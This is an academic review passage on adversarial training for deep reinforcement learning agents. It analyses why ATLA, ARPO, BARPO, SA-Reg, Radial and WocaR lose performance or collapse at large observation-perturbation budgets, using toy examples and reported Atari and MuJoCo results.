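Early experiments added attacks to the training of deep Q-networks, which learn from random samples of past steps stored in a replay buffer. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, took agents that had nearly mastered the Atari games Breakout and Pong and kept training them while attacking some of the frames. The gradient attack had a budget of 0.004, about one brightness step.

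When Behzadan and Munir attacked 20% or 40% of the frames, the agents' scores fell steadily to a low point and then recovered. Without attacks, these agents ended up playing almost as well as the originals. At 80% or 100%, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended, even though they were already skilled when the attacks began. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery begins once the buffer holds enough attacked frames for the random samples to represent the attack. This could explain the delay at 20% and 40%, but it doesn't explain the failure at 100%, where attacked frames fill the buffer fastest. A lost learning signal would explain it better, since an agent misled on every frame may lose nearly every rally and store little except losses.

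The agents that did recover gained only modest protection. According to Zhang and colleagues in 2020, Behzadan and Munir's training raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to about −5, which is still a loss. Zhang and colleagues also trained their own agents with half the frames under attack. These agents lost nominal return and gained no robustness against the stronger PGD attack. On Pong, their agent scored 10.1 undisturbed and −21 under attack. On Freeway, it scored 25.4 undisturbed, compared with 34.0 for an ordinary agent, and 0 under attack. On BankHeist, it scored 1,126 undisturbed, compared with 1,308 for an ordinary agent, and 9 under attack.

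Zhang and colleagues warned, citing earlier work, that putting attacked states into the replay buffer makes training unstable. However, their own robot experiments suggest that collapse can happen without a buffer. PPO has no replay buffer, yet their PPO agent collapsed on Hopper when they attacked every step. DDPG does have one, and at the same budget its nominal return on Hopper fell from 3,302 to 973, a large loss but smaller than PPO's. The comparison is rough because DDPG faced the usual critic attack, while PPO faced a variant that showed the agent whichever reading its own value network rated lowest.

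### Chasing a moving opponent

A learned adversary adds a problem that exists even when rewards are easy to reach. The two-action toy problem shows this. Let the agent, which has no memory, play a₁ with probability x, and let the adversary choose the rule that favours a₁ with probability y. The agent's success rate is then

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) = ½ + 2(x − ½)(y − ½)

The most robust policy is x = ½. Suppose both sides learn by small gradient steps, starting from x = 0.8 and y = ½. The adversary shifts towards the rule that favours a₂. The agent then plays a₂ more often, the adversary shifts back, and the cycle repeats in the other direction. If both update at the same moment, the swings grow until the probabilities reach 0 or 1, but if they take turns, the swings stay the same size. If each step then moves one side by a tenth of the other's distance from ½, x goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and back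 about every 63 rounds.

The agent passes through the robust policy twice in each cycle but never stays there, so its final worst-case success rate can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on when training stops. But x averages ½ over a full cycle, so averaging the agent's past policies would give the robust one.

Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar found in a 2020 analysis that gradient training of agent and adversary can be unstable even in linear control problems for which the robust controller can be computed. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) cite this analysis in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. The problem is harder with neural networks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that finding the equilibrium, the point at which neither side can gain by changing, may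 be prohibitively difficult for the irregular objectives of deep reinforcement learning.

As the adversary changes, the agent's value estimates also go out of date. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it falls, with a discount factor of 0.99, and stays upright against the current adversary with probability 0.99 per step. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, and its value network learns to predict that. The adversary then improves and lowers the probability to 0.98, so the true value drops to about 34. In the next batch, nearly every action turns out worse than the network predicted, so PPO makes those actions less likely, including the good ones. Many implementations first subtract the batch's average advantage, but this only removes error that is equal in all states, and a new adversary usually does more harm in some states than in others.

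A replay buffer makes this worse because the agent keeps learning from experience collected against old versions of the adversary. If the buffer holds the last million steps and the adversary changes every 2,000 steps, the agent learns from data on 500 versions, 499 of them outdated.

### What happened in ATLA

ATLA, the alternating method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits this problem. The agent and the adversary each get only one PPO update per round, so neither changes much before the other can respond. Both also discard their old batches, so neither learns from data collected against earlier opponents, though the value networks still lag behind. The agent's value network learns from the false readings the agent received, and performance was worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it the true states instead. They sometimes had to strengthen the entropy bonus, a reward for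 varied actions, to keep the agent exploring. On three of the four tasks they trained for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

The table gives nominal return followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack. "Memory" means the agent used a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier readings, and "penalty" means training also included a regulariser.

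| Task | Ordinary PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Plain ATLA reduced nominal return by 14% to 30%, and none of the reported agents collapsed. Zhang and colleagues write that training against an adversary takes longer but reliably converged in all their environments. But each figure comes from the median agent, so the table cannot show how often individual runs went badly.

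They also tested the version with memory and penalty at five points during training. On Hopper, its nominal return went from 3,440 to 1,161, then to 3,013, 3,569 and 3,291. On Walker2d, it rose from 989 to 3,506, fell to 2,203, and then rose to about 3,800. On Ant and HalfCheetah, it rose throughout. The agent and adversary repeatedly adapting to each other might have caused the drops on Hopper and Walker2d. But PPO's results also vary a lot without an adversary, and Zhang and colleagues give no matching series for an ordinary agent.

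ATLA's Hopper agents learned at a budget of 0.075, where the agents trained in 2020 collapsed. This is odd, because ATLA's adversary learns to plan ahead and should be more dangerous. The difference may come from the start of training. A new adversary network has not yet learned the agent's weaknesses, so its first disturbances probably do little more harm than random noise, and it becomes dangerous only as the agent becomes competent. A gradient attack can exploit the agent's network from the first step. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the Hopper agent they trained under a critic-based attack in 2021 did not collapse either.

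### Attempts to make joint training stable

Researchers have often dealt with instability by choosing a weaker adversary. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes tuning the adversary's strength so that the agent got enough adversarial practice but could still perform as well as before. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) capped the adversary's force on each of their four tasks explicitly to prevent collapse. This is sensible, but as a result much of the published evidence comes from budgets that researchers had already adjusted to make training work.

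Other researchers changed the adversary's goal. Huang and colleagues showed why this may be necessary with a simulated car that has to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. In their version of the usual method, the adversary made three updates for each one by the agent, and its reward was the negative of the agent's. After about 20 rounds, the adversary had learned to make the other car block the lane before the agent could enter it. The agent learned only to drive into the end of the ramp, and its nominal return fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there for the rest of training.

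In their alternative, the adversary maximises

α · (−agent's return) + (1 − α) · (best achievable return)

They estimate the second term by training another agent, the oracle, against the same adversary. At α = 1 the adversary is the ordinary hostile one. At α = ½ it looks for situations in which the agent does much worse than the oracle, so it no longer benefits from blocking the lane for both of them. The agent trained this way learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the far one.

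Huang and colleagues changed the agent's learning rule as well. They treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other replies, so each update to the agent accounts for the adversary's response. In the toy problem, an agent that expected the best reply would treat its success rate as ½ − |x − ½| and move to x = ½ without circling. For neural networks, the method estimates the reply from second derivatives, and the computation they require grows with the square of the number of weights. Huang and colleagues varied α but did not train at larger budgets.

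Averaging over past policies is another way to stop the circling. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested a form of this, called fictitious self-play, on a self-driving car. It worked well only when the adversary's reward also included a cooperative part. With a purely hostile adversary, it did poorly, as did variants of RARL, the alternating method of Pinto and colleagues, probably because the adversary became too strong for the agent to recover, according to the paper. Training against a population of adversaries, with one drawn at random for each episode, follows similar reasoning, since updating one adversary changes only part of what the agent faces. This would not help if every adversary could make the task impossible.

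Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, remove the need to train a separate adversary. They point out that alternating training doubles the number of steps needed. It also fits badly with algorithms that use stored experience, because the adversary needs a frozen agent to learn from and these algorithms constantly update the agent. They prove that, for a fixed agent, the adversary's value function is the agent's with the sign reversed. Their method therefore derives harmful readings from the agent's value network, with a penalty that keeps the adversary from concentrating too heavily on a few of them. The adversary needs no episodes of its own and changes along with the agent's estimates.

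Two methods from Wu and colleagues leave the adversary in place and try to make the value estimates steadier. Both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning algorithm that uses a replay buffer and two value networks, called critics, and takes the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating value. In their 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues argue that attacks make the critics' estimates differ, so that taking the lower one consistently underestimates value. If the lower estimate is 0.1 below the average at every step, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the learned value ends up about 10 too low. To counter this, they penalise the squared difference between the critics. UACER, from 2025, averages a larger group of critics and adds a bonus for disagreement, with the bonus shrinking during training.

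The UACER experiments also give a rare measurement of instability with and without an adversary. Every five rounds, Wu and colleagues measured the agent's average return across a range of masses and frictions with no adversary present, then calculated the average percentage drop from one measurement to the next.

| Task | SAC, no adversary | RARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 60.5% | 56.4% | 17.4% |
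| Walker-Run | 3.4% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Hopper-Hop | 33.4% | 30.2% | 27.9% |
| Cheetah-Run | 4.5% | 6.9% | 7.7% |

At these capped forces, most of the measured instability seems to come from the task and the learning algorithm, although Wu and colleagues present UACER as a fix for instability that the adversary causes. On three of the four tasks, SAC fluctuated about as much without an adversary as RARL did with one, and on Cheetah-Run the difference is well within the error margins. UACER may help because steadier value estimates are useful in general. It did produce more robust agents, scoring 97 on Hopper-Hop against a new adversary trained to attack the finished agent, while RARL scored 14.

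### Telling the causes apart

A missing reward signal and a changing adversary should produce different symptoms during training. If the signal is missing, return stays flat from the start and hardly any episodes reach the later part of the task. If the changing adversary is the problem, return rises and falls, the value network's predictions are worst just after the adversary updates, and the agent may start losing to earlier adversaries that it used to beat.

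An experiment could distinguish the possible causes of collapse more reliably. After a collapse, the experimenter would freeze the adversary and train two more agents against it, one from scratch and one that already performs the task well without perturbations.

| New agent | Skilled agent | Likely cause of the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | Learns | The adversary kept changing |
| Fails | Learns | The new agent never reached useful rewards |
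| Fails | Fails | The adversary makes the task impossible, or nearly so |

The test has two weaknesses. An adversary trained against a collapsed agent may have learned to exploit only that agent's faults, so a new agent could beat it easily. The second row could also describe an agent that reaches rewards but settles on a poor policy, so the experimenter would need to count how often the new agent gets far into the task.

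Huang and colleagues' oracle comes close to this test, since it trains against the current adversary until it stops improving, but they use it to set the adversary's reward, not to diagnose failures. They also compared three learning rules on the same game, with α fixed at ½ to keep the task solvable. The rule that anticipates the adversary's reply gave steadier training and less variation between runs than either form of alternating updates. So changes in the opponent during training matter even when rewards are within reach, and the Walker-Run experiment indicates that the timing of attacks also matters when every opponent is changing.

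Neither experiment raised the budget, and the two causes might dominate at different attack strengths. Behzadan and Munir came closest to testing increasing strength, and found a threshold somewhere between 40% and 80% of frames attacked. They varied how often the attack struck but kept the size of each disturbance fixed. They also recomputed the attack from the agent's latest network throughout, so the attack changed whenever the agent learned, and either cause could have produced the threshold.

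## How a strong adversary traps learning at poor policies

An agent can settle on a poor policy even when it collects plenty of reward and a much better policy exists. Li and colleagues offer this as the reason their HalfCheetah agent lost 72% of its nominal return. They compare two policy-gradient training methods. Standard policy optimisation (SPO) raises nominal return, and adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO) raises return against the strongest adversary for the current policy.

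Li and colleagues again let the adversary give the agent only readings that leave the best action unchanged, so that SPO and ARPO have the same best policy. If the two methods learn different policies, the difference comes from how each method searches for one.

Both searches can stop at a first-order stationary policy that performs much worse than the best one. A gradient method adjusts the weights in small steps that raise the return, and it stops when no small step raises it further, even if very different weights would do better.

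### How the adversary digs valleys

A policy's worst-case return is its nominal return minus the damage its strongest adversary can do. This damage is small for robust policies and large for fragile ones. If fragile policies lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, subtracting the damage creates a valley in worst-case return between them, even where nominal return rises gently from one to the other.

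Li and colleagues show this with an example that has two states and two actions. In s₂, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 for either action. Action a₁ keeps it there with probability 0.8, while a₂ almost always sends it back to s₁. In s₁, a₁ gives a reward of −0.45 and reaches s₂ with probability 0.3, while a₂ gives a reward of −0.1 but reaches s₂ with probability 0.01. The discount factor is 0.9. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability α of playing a₁ in s₁ and the probability β of playing a₁ in s₂. The adversary may report either state to the agent as the other.

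The best policy plays a₁ on both readings, so the adversary can't harm it. But giving up reward to reach s₂ is worthwhile only if the agent then tends to stay there. Raising α therefore increases return when β is above about 0.777 and lowers it when β is below that. Raising β always increases return. The table gives returns averaged over the two starting states.

| Policy | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
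|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| a₂ in s₁, a₁ in s₂ | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| Always a₂ | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| a₁ in s₁, a₂ in s₂ | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Without an adversary, an agent that always plays a₂ can easily improve in two steps. It first learns to stay in s₂, which raises its return from −0.65 to 0.22, and then learns to accept the penalty for getting there, which raises it to 1.03. An adversary that swaps the agent's readings of the two states blocks the first step. The policy learned in that step acts differently in the two states, so the swap turns it into the worst policy in the problem.

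The agent could instead raise α and β together, which gives the adversary nothing to exploit. But this first lowers the agent's return, to about −0.94 when both are 0.34, and the return does not recover to above −0.65 until both exceed 0.63. Always playing a₂ is therefore a stationary point for ARPO, though not for SPO.

Li and colleagues report that about a third of starting policies end at this point. When β is below the threshold, ARPO's gradient pushes the two probabilities towards each other. If they meet below 0.34, they fall together to 0, and if they meet above it, they rise together to 1.

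In this example, a policy is robust, meaning that the adversary cannot lower its performance, if α = β or if β is at most 0.777 and no larger than α. On a plane with α and β as axes, the policies that meet the second condition fill a broad area that includes the trap. When β is above 0.777, only policies on the line α = β are robust, and the best policy is at the far end of that line. The area and this part of the line meet only where both probabilities are 0.777, so an agent that stayed robust throughout training would have to pass through exactly that point to get from the trap to the best policy. The worst policy is also robust, because the adversary cannot make it perform any worse.

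The adversary in this example can falsify every reading, so its budget is as large as it can be. Suppose that it could falsify each reading only with probability ε. For an agent that always plays a₂, raising β slightly would then change the worst-case return at a rate of

0.25(1 − ε) − 1.82ε

The first term is the gain from staying in s₂ more often, and the second is the loss when a false reading makes the agent play a₁ in s₁. The sum is positive when ε is below about 0.12, so the agent can still leave the poor policy in small steps. Above that budget, every small step makes its worst case worse. A trap can therefore appear once the budget passes a threshold, even though the best policy is the same at every budget.

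### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that ARPO approaches a stationary policy point. After K updates,

average of ‖gradient of worst-case return‖² ≤ 4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2L₁²δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, and Δ is the gap between the initial worst-case return and the best possible one. L limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, L₁ limits how fast it changes with the false reading, and δ measures how far the adversary falls short of the strongest one. The first term halves when training lasts four times as long, but the second shrinks only with a better adversary.

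The theorem assumes that gradients are bounded and change smoothly, that the states the agent visits change smoothly with the policy and the adversary, and that the noise has limited variance. It also assumes that, within the budget, the estimated value is strongly convex in the false reading, meaning that it curves upward everywhere with a curvature of at least μ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness and strong convexity may not strictly hold for deep networks.

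Strong convexity fails in a common case. The estimate in the proof multiplies an action's estimated return by the logarithm of its probability. Robot policies usually draw actions from a normal distribution with a fixed width. The action at the centre of that distribution is most probable when the reading is true, so if its return is positive, the estimate has a maximum at the true reading rather than a minimum.

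Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem limits the size of the gradient, not how good the policy is. The gradient may also be tiny when a robot falls over immediately and learns nothing, so the theorem is equally compatible with training collapse and success. SPO reaches its own stationary points at the same rate, so the theorem can't explain why ARPO ends up lower.

Another of their theorems relates robustness to the flatness of the peak, meaning how little return changes when the weights shift. They take this to suggest that enough robustness may help an agent generalise. But the theorem assumes a learning rate of at least 2 divided by the smallest curvature at the peak. A noiseless gradient step at that rate overshoots the peak and lands at least as far away on the other side, so training would not normally settle there.

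### What happened on the simulated robots

Li and colleagues then compared SPO and ARPO on the four MuJoCo tasks, using PPO and the usual budgets. They repeated each training setup 17 times and reported the median agent. The budget rose linearly from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training.

Their version of ARPO collects episodes without attacks. After each batch, it searches for the false reading that minimizes PPO's objective for each recorded action, then updates the policy as if the agent had acted on that reading. The adversary therefore never makes the robot fall during training, so such falls cannot be what deprives the agent of useful experience. This version also differs from the algorithm in the theorem, which collects its episodes under attack.

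| Task | SPO, nominal | ARPO, nominal | SPO, worst case | ARPO, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

ARPO raised the worst-case return on every task but lowered nominal return by 32% to 72%. On Ant, the worst attack reduced the ARPO agent's return by only about 4%, but the ordinary agent scored higher under the MAD attack (1,768) than the ARPO agent did with no attack.

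On Hopper, the critic attack raised the ARPO agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156. False readings within the budget led the agent to better actions than the true readings did, so the performance lost to a well-chosen defence does not fully explain its low nominal return.

The largest loss was on Humanoid, which has a 348-dimensional observation. The SPO agent scored 5,227 and the ARPO agent 551. The worst of four attacks lowered ARPO's score only to 522. Scores this low could mean that training collapsed or that the agent learned a stable but mediocre policy, and the final return alone is not enough to tell which happened.

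### Replacing the strongest adversary

If the strongest adversary causes the valleys, a less harmful one should make them shallower. Li and colleagues test this with BARPO (bilevel ARPO). The agent still maximises its return under attack, but the adversary looks for the permitted reading that most changes the policy's output, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than the one that minimises the return. The strongest adversary does the most damage by definition, so every policy's return against BARPO's adversary is at least as high as its return against the strongest one.

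After each batch of undisturbed episodes, BARPO takes ten small, slightly random steps to find such a reading for each state the agent visited. It then updates the policy with PPO's objective computed at those readings. The full version adds guidance from standard training:

total loss = PPO loss at true readings + κ · PPO loss at false readings

The weight κ is 0.1, 0.3 or 1. Unlike a penalty on changes in output, this loss allows the agent to act differently on a false reading as long as the action is still good.

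In the two-state example, this adversary removes the trap. It swaps every reading, whatever the policy is, because reporting the other state always changes the output most. The agent can adapt because the swap never changes. If it starts by always playing a₂, it first learns to play a₁ when it reads s₁, because the true state is then s₂. It then learns to play a₁ when it reads s₂ too, which gives it the best policy.

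But the largest change in output is not always the most harmful. For the worst policy in the table, the swap raises return from −2.09 to 0.22. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given small change in output, an adversary found by lowering the agent's value does at least a certain amount of damage. This does not imply that the reading with the largest change in output does nearly the most damage.

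On the robots, Li and colleagues trained both methods with and without guidance. The table gives nominal return followed by worst-case return.

| Task | ARPO | BARPO, no guidance | ARPO with guidance | BARPO with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
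| Ant | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Changing only the adversary raised nominal return by 75% to 156% on the four main tasks. Worst-case return rose by 61% to 209% on three of them, but by only 4% on Hopper. On Humanoid, the same change raised nominal return from 551 to 6,177. Adding guidance to BARPO raised nominal return further on every task, though only slightly on Hopper, but it lowered worst-case return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Guided BARPO still had a higher worst-case return than the regularisers SA, Radial and WocaR on all four main tasks.

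Guidance also restored most of ARPO's nominal return without any change to the adversary. On HalfCheetah, it raised nominal return from 1,412 to 4,997 but left worst-case return almost unchanged, and on Ant it lowered worst-case return. When both methods had guidance, the new adversary therefore mainly improved worst-case return rather than nominal return.

### Whether the landscape is to blame

BARPO without guidance had higher nominal and worst-case returns than ARPO on all four tasks at the same perturbation budgets. ARPO's lower nominal return therefore did not come with the best possible worst-case return, at least as far as six attacks can measure it.

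It is less certain that valleys stopped them. The landscape pictures are schematic drawings or come from tiny problems, and a network with thousands of weights may have ways around a valley that a policy with only two probabilities lacks. For the robots, Li and colleagues report returns and training curves but not the size of the gradient where training ended. They also report only the median of 17 runs. If traps were the cause, as in the two-state example, some initial weights might lead to good policies and others to poor ones, which the full set of results could show.

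Their claim that guidance leaves numerous low-return traps in place is also doubtful. In the guidance experiment, guided ARPO's nominal return was about the same as that of ordinary training on HalfCheetah and Ant, higher on Hopper, and only 10% lower on Walker2d. The guided agents were fragile, but they were not stuck at low nominal returns.

The choice of κ could explain part of their fragility. In Li and colleagues' tests on Ant, guided BARPO with κ = 0.3 scored 5,557 nominally and 1,413 in the worst case, close to guided ARPO's result. With κ = 1, it scored 5,024 and 2,825. Li and colleagues report guided ARPO at only one setting per task, so the two adversaries may differ less than they appear to in the table.

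PPO's objective may also explain plain ARPO's low returns. PPO multiplies each action's influence on the weights by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. ARPO computes the new probability at the false reading and the old one at the true reading. If an action turned out well, the adversary picks the false reading that makes the policy least likely to choose it, so the ratio is small. If the action turned out badly, the adversary picks the reading that makes the policy most likely to choose it, so the ratio is large, and PPO's clipping does not limit the ratio in that case.

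If false readings changed the probabilities tenfold, the ratio would be 0.1 for good actions and 10 for bad ones. The agent would learn mostly what to avoid and very little about how to run. BARPO's adversary does not take into account how an action turned out, so it has no such systematic bias. Its success would fit this explanation just as well as the one about valleys.

Restarting ARPO from a finished BARPO agent would help distinguish the two explanations. If the return held steady, that would indicate that ARPO can keep a good policy and had only failed to reach one. If the return fell back towards 1,412 on HalfCheetah, that would indicate that ARPO's updates drive the agent away from good policies, and starting from a better policy would not be enough to fix the problem.

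None of the experiments tests whether traps become more common as the budget grows. Li and colleagues varied κ, the number of steps in BARPO's search for a false reading, and the size of those steps. Doubling the number of steps or tripling their size changed nominal return by less than 8%. But they kept ε at its usual value in every run, so the robot experiments don't show whether there is a threshold like the one at 0.12 in the two-state example.

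## Why penalties and certified bounds stop working at large budgets

Regularisation-based training runs its episodes without an adversary, so attacks cannot hide the reward from the agent or keep changing during training. A large budget ε still causes problems because the penalty favours policies that react weakly to observations, and the usual way of computing it overestimates what an adversary could do, by a margin that grows with ε.

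### Three penalties and what they measure

SA-Reg, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the basic penalty on changes in the policy's output:

L_SA = average over visited states of ( max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) ) )

For PPO, the measure of change D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. DDPG outputs a single action, so the penalty is the distance between the actions for the two readings. For a deep Q-network, the penalty applies when a permitted reading could make another action look better than the preferred one, or nearly as good.

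A plain gradient search for the observation that most changes the policy's output can't start from the true state, because the change and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or use neural-network verification tools to compute an upper bound on the change.

Radial also considers whether the changed action would be costly. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, define its loss as

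L = κ · (usual loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss under attack)

with κ = 0.5 for the simulated robots and 0.8 for deep Q-networks. For PPO, the second term is PPO's own objective computed with pessimistic probabilities. An action that turned out well gets the lowest probability that any permitted reading could give it, and an action that turned out badly gets the highest.

For a deep Q-network, the second term compares the ranges within which an attack could move the estimated values of two actions. If the chosen action is worth G more than the alternative, the penalty is G times the sum of the overlap between their ranges and a safety margin of G/2. The penalty is therefore small when the two actions are nearly equal in value.

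WocaR looks further ahead. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train a second value network to estimate the return if an adversary attacks at every future step:

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

Here A(s′) is the set of actions that a permitted false reading could make the agent choose in s′. An attack on observations can only change the agent's action, so training can take the minimum over these actions instead of running the attack, and the network can learn from ordinary episodes. The policy's loss then favours actions with a high Q_wc.

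Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are safe when nothing disturbs the agent. SA-Reg makes the agent's steps steadier on whichever route it takes, but a very small error can still be fatal next to the bomb. WocaR gives the agent a reason to take the other route. The full WocaR method also includes SA-Reg's penalty, with more weight on states where the choice of action matters most, such as when the ball is near the agent's paddle in Pong.

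### A policy with no penalty ignores its observations

SA-Reg's penalty is zero only if the policy's output is the same for every permitted reading of each visited state. Two visited states less than 2ε apart share a permitted reading, so a policy with zero penalty must give the same output for both. If a chain of such states spans a region, the output must be the same across the whole region, as it was under the consistency assumption.

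As the budget grows, perturbed readings from different regions of the state space start to overlap. If two clusters of states are 0.2 apart, their perturbed readings don't overlap at ε = 0.075, so the policy can act differently in each cluster without a penalty. At ε = 0.15 they do overlap, and acting differently incurs a penalty. The coin-toss policy from the three-state example incurs no penalty at any budget, but it earns only half the possible nominal return.

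Training does not require a penalty of zero, because the agent can accept some penalty in exchange for reward. PPO's robot policies show how this compromise changes with the budget. They draw each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ. If σ does not depend on the state, the divergence for a single action is

D = ( μ(ŝ) − μ(s) )² / (2σ²)

Suppose a controller has one reading x and a mean action of kx, and the best value of k without a penalty is k*. A false reading can shift the mean by kε, so the penalty is k²ε²/(2σ²). If the nominal cost of using the wrong k grows with (k − k*)², as in linear control, the best compromise is

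k = k* / (1 + bε²)

where b is the penalty weight λ divided by σ² and by a constant for how costly a wrong k is. If the controller reacts at 90% of its ideal strength at ε = 0.05, it reacts at 50% at ε = 0.15 and at 8% at ε = 0.5. PPO usually reduces σ as the agent improves, and halving σ makes b four times as large. The same λ therefore suppresses reactions more strongly late in training. Lowering λ as ε rises would preserve the reactions, but a larger disturbance would then move the action further.

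Oikarinen and colleagues saw a nearly constant policy when they varied Radial's safety margin on two Atari games. The margin is a fraction of G, 0.5 by default. They trained every agent at a budget of 1/255.

| Margin | RoadRunner, nominal | RoadRunner, attacked at 5/255 | BankHeist, nominal | BankHeist, attacked at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20,385 | 11,220 | 1,348 | 1,114 |
| 0.5 | 44,495 | 23,820 | 1,350 | 1,183 |
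| 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 896 | 896 |

At a margin of 0.75, the agents played badly but were robust, with each scoring exactly the same at all four attack strengths, including zero. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was too strict and the policy collapsed to a simple one.

Raising the margin makes the penalty harder to eliminate, much as a larger budget does. If an attack can move each value by w in either direction, the penalty is zero only when 2w is at most (1 − margin) · G. Raising the margin from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore halves the largest w allowed, which is as demanding as doubling ε if w grows in proportion to ε.

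But strictness can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues trained Radial on RoadRunner at three and five times this budget, and it still scored about 35,000 points. The agent with the loosest margin also lost more than half of its nominal return on RoadRunner, although a weaker requirement should have reduced it less. Variation between training runs may account for part of both results.

### How interval bounds widen

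To find the range within which an attack could move an output, Radial uses interval bound propagation. This method starts with an interval of ±ε around each number in the observation and calculates the resulting intervals one layer at a time. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If all the inputs can vary by the same amount, the sum can vary by that amount times the total of the absolute weights, which is the layer's gain. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and never widens an interval. After n layers with gain g, an output can therefore vary by up to

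w = ε · gⁿ

in either direction. With a gain of 5 and three layers, w is 125 times the budget.

| ε | w | Lead that guarantees an unchanged action |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 5/255 | 2.45 | 4.9 |
| 15/255 | 7.4 | 14.7 |

If the preferred action is worth 1 more than the next best, the bounds are barely tight enough to guarantee that it stays preferred at the smallest budget. At 15/255, they are so loose that the adversary could reverse almost any preference without violating them.

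Much of this width arises because interval propagation ignores how units depend on each other. Suppose two units each copy the same input, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval propagation gives a range of ±2ε because it lets the two copies vary separately. Rectangular ambiguity sets are pessimistic for a similar reason, since they let the adversary choose separately at every step.

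Convex relaxation gives tighter bounds because it tracks how each unit depends on the original observation, so its bounds would account for the copies cancelling. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which is exact if no permitted reading can move the unit's input across zero. If the input can range from −r to r, the upper line lies r/2 above the true output at zero. A larger budget increases r and allows more units' inputs to cross zero, so these bounds also become looser.

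Training can tighten the bounds by shrinking the weights. To keep w the same at 15/255 as it was at 1/255, the product of the three layers' gains must fall from 125 to 8.3, or about 2 per layer. But then no output can change by more than 8.3 per unit of change in the observation, so the network can't represent a value that changes by 1 between two screens that differ by 0.1.

Loose bounds also distort what the agent learns from. For example, a recorded action might lie one standard deviation from a PPO policy's mean. If the bounds allow the mean to move by 0.3 standard deviations, Radial multiplies the action's influence by 0.71 when the action turned out well and by 1.29 when it turned out badly. If the bounds allow the mean to move by 3 standard deviations, the factors become 0.0006 and 1.65. The agent then learns almost nothing from the attack term about which actions work, as may have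 happened with ARPO, but it still learns this from the usual loss.

WocaR's estimate can become uninformative at large budgets for a different reason. Liang and colleagues note that convex relaxation gives a set of actions that contains A(s′) but may be larger, so the learned value is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. If the set grows to include every action, the equation for Q_wc no longer depends on the policy and gives the return if the adversary chose every action from the next step onward. For a robot that one bad action can topple, that return is about one step's reward, whatever the agent does now. At the usual budgets, Liang and colleagues found that the estimate rose and fell with the actual return under a strong attack on Walker2d and Ant, so the bounds were still informative.

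### Whether tighter bounds help

Oikarinen and colleagues used interval bounds to train a deep Q-network with SA-Reg on BankHeist, at a budget of only 1/255. The network scored 0 even without an attack. The usual version of SA-Reg, which uses tighter bounds, scored 1,238.

Radial did not have this problem. It scored 1,350 on BankHeist with interval bounds and 1,338 with tighter bounds. On RoadRunner, it scored 44,495 with interval bounds and 35,240 with tighter bounds. Loose bounds can therefore work, probably because training adjusts the weights until the bounds become reasonably tight.

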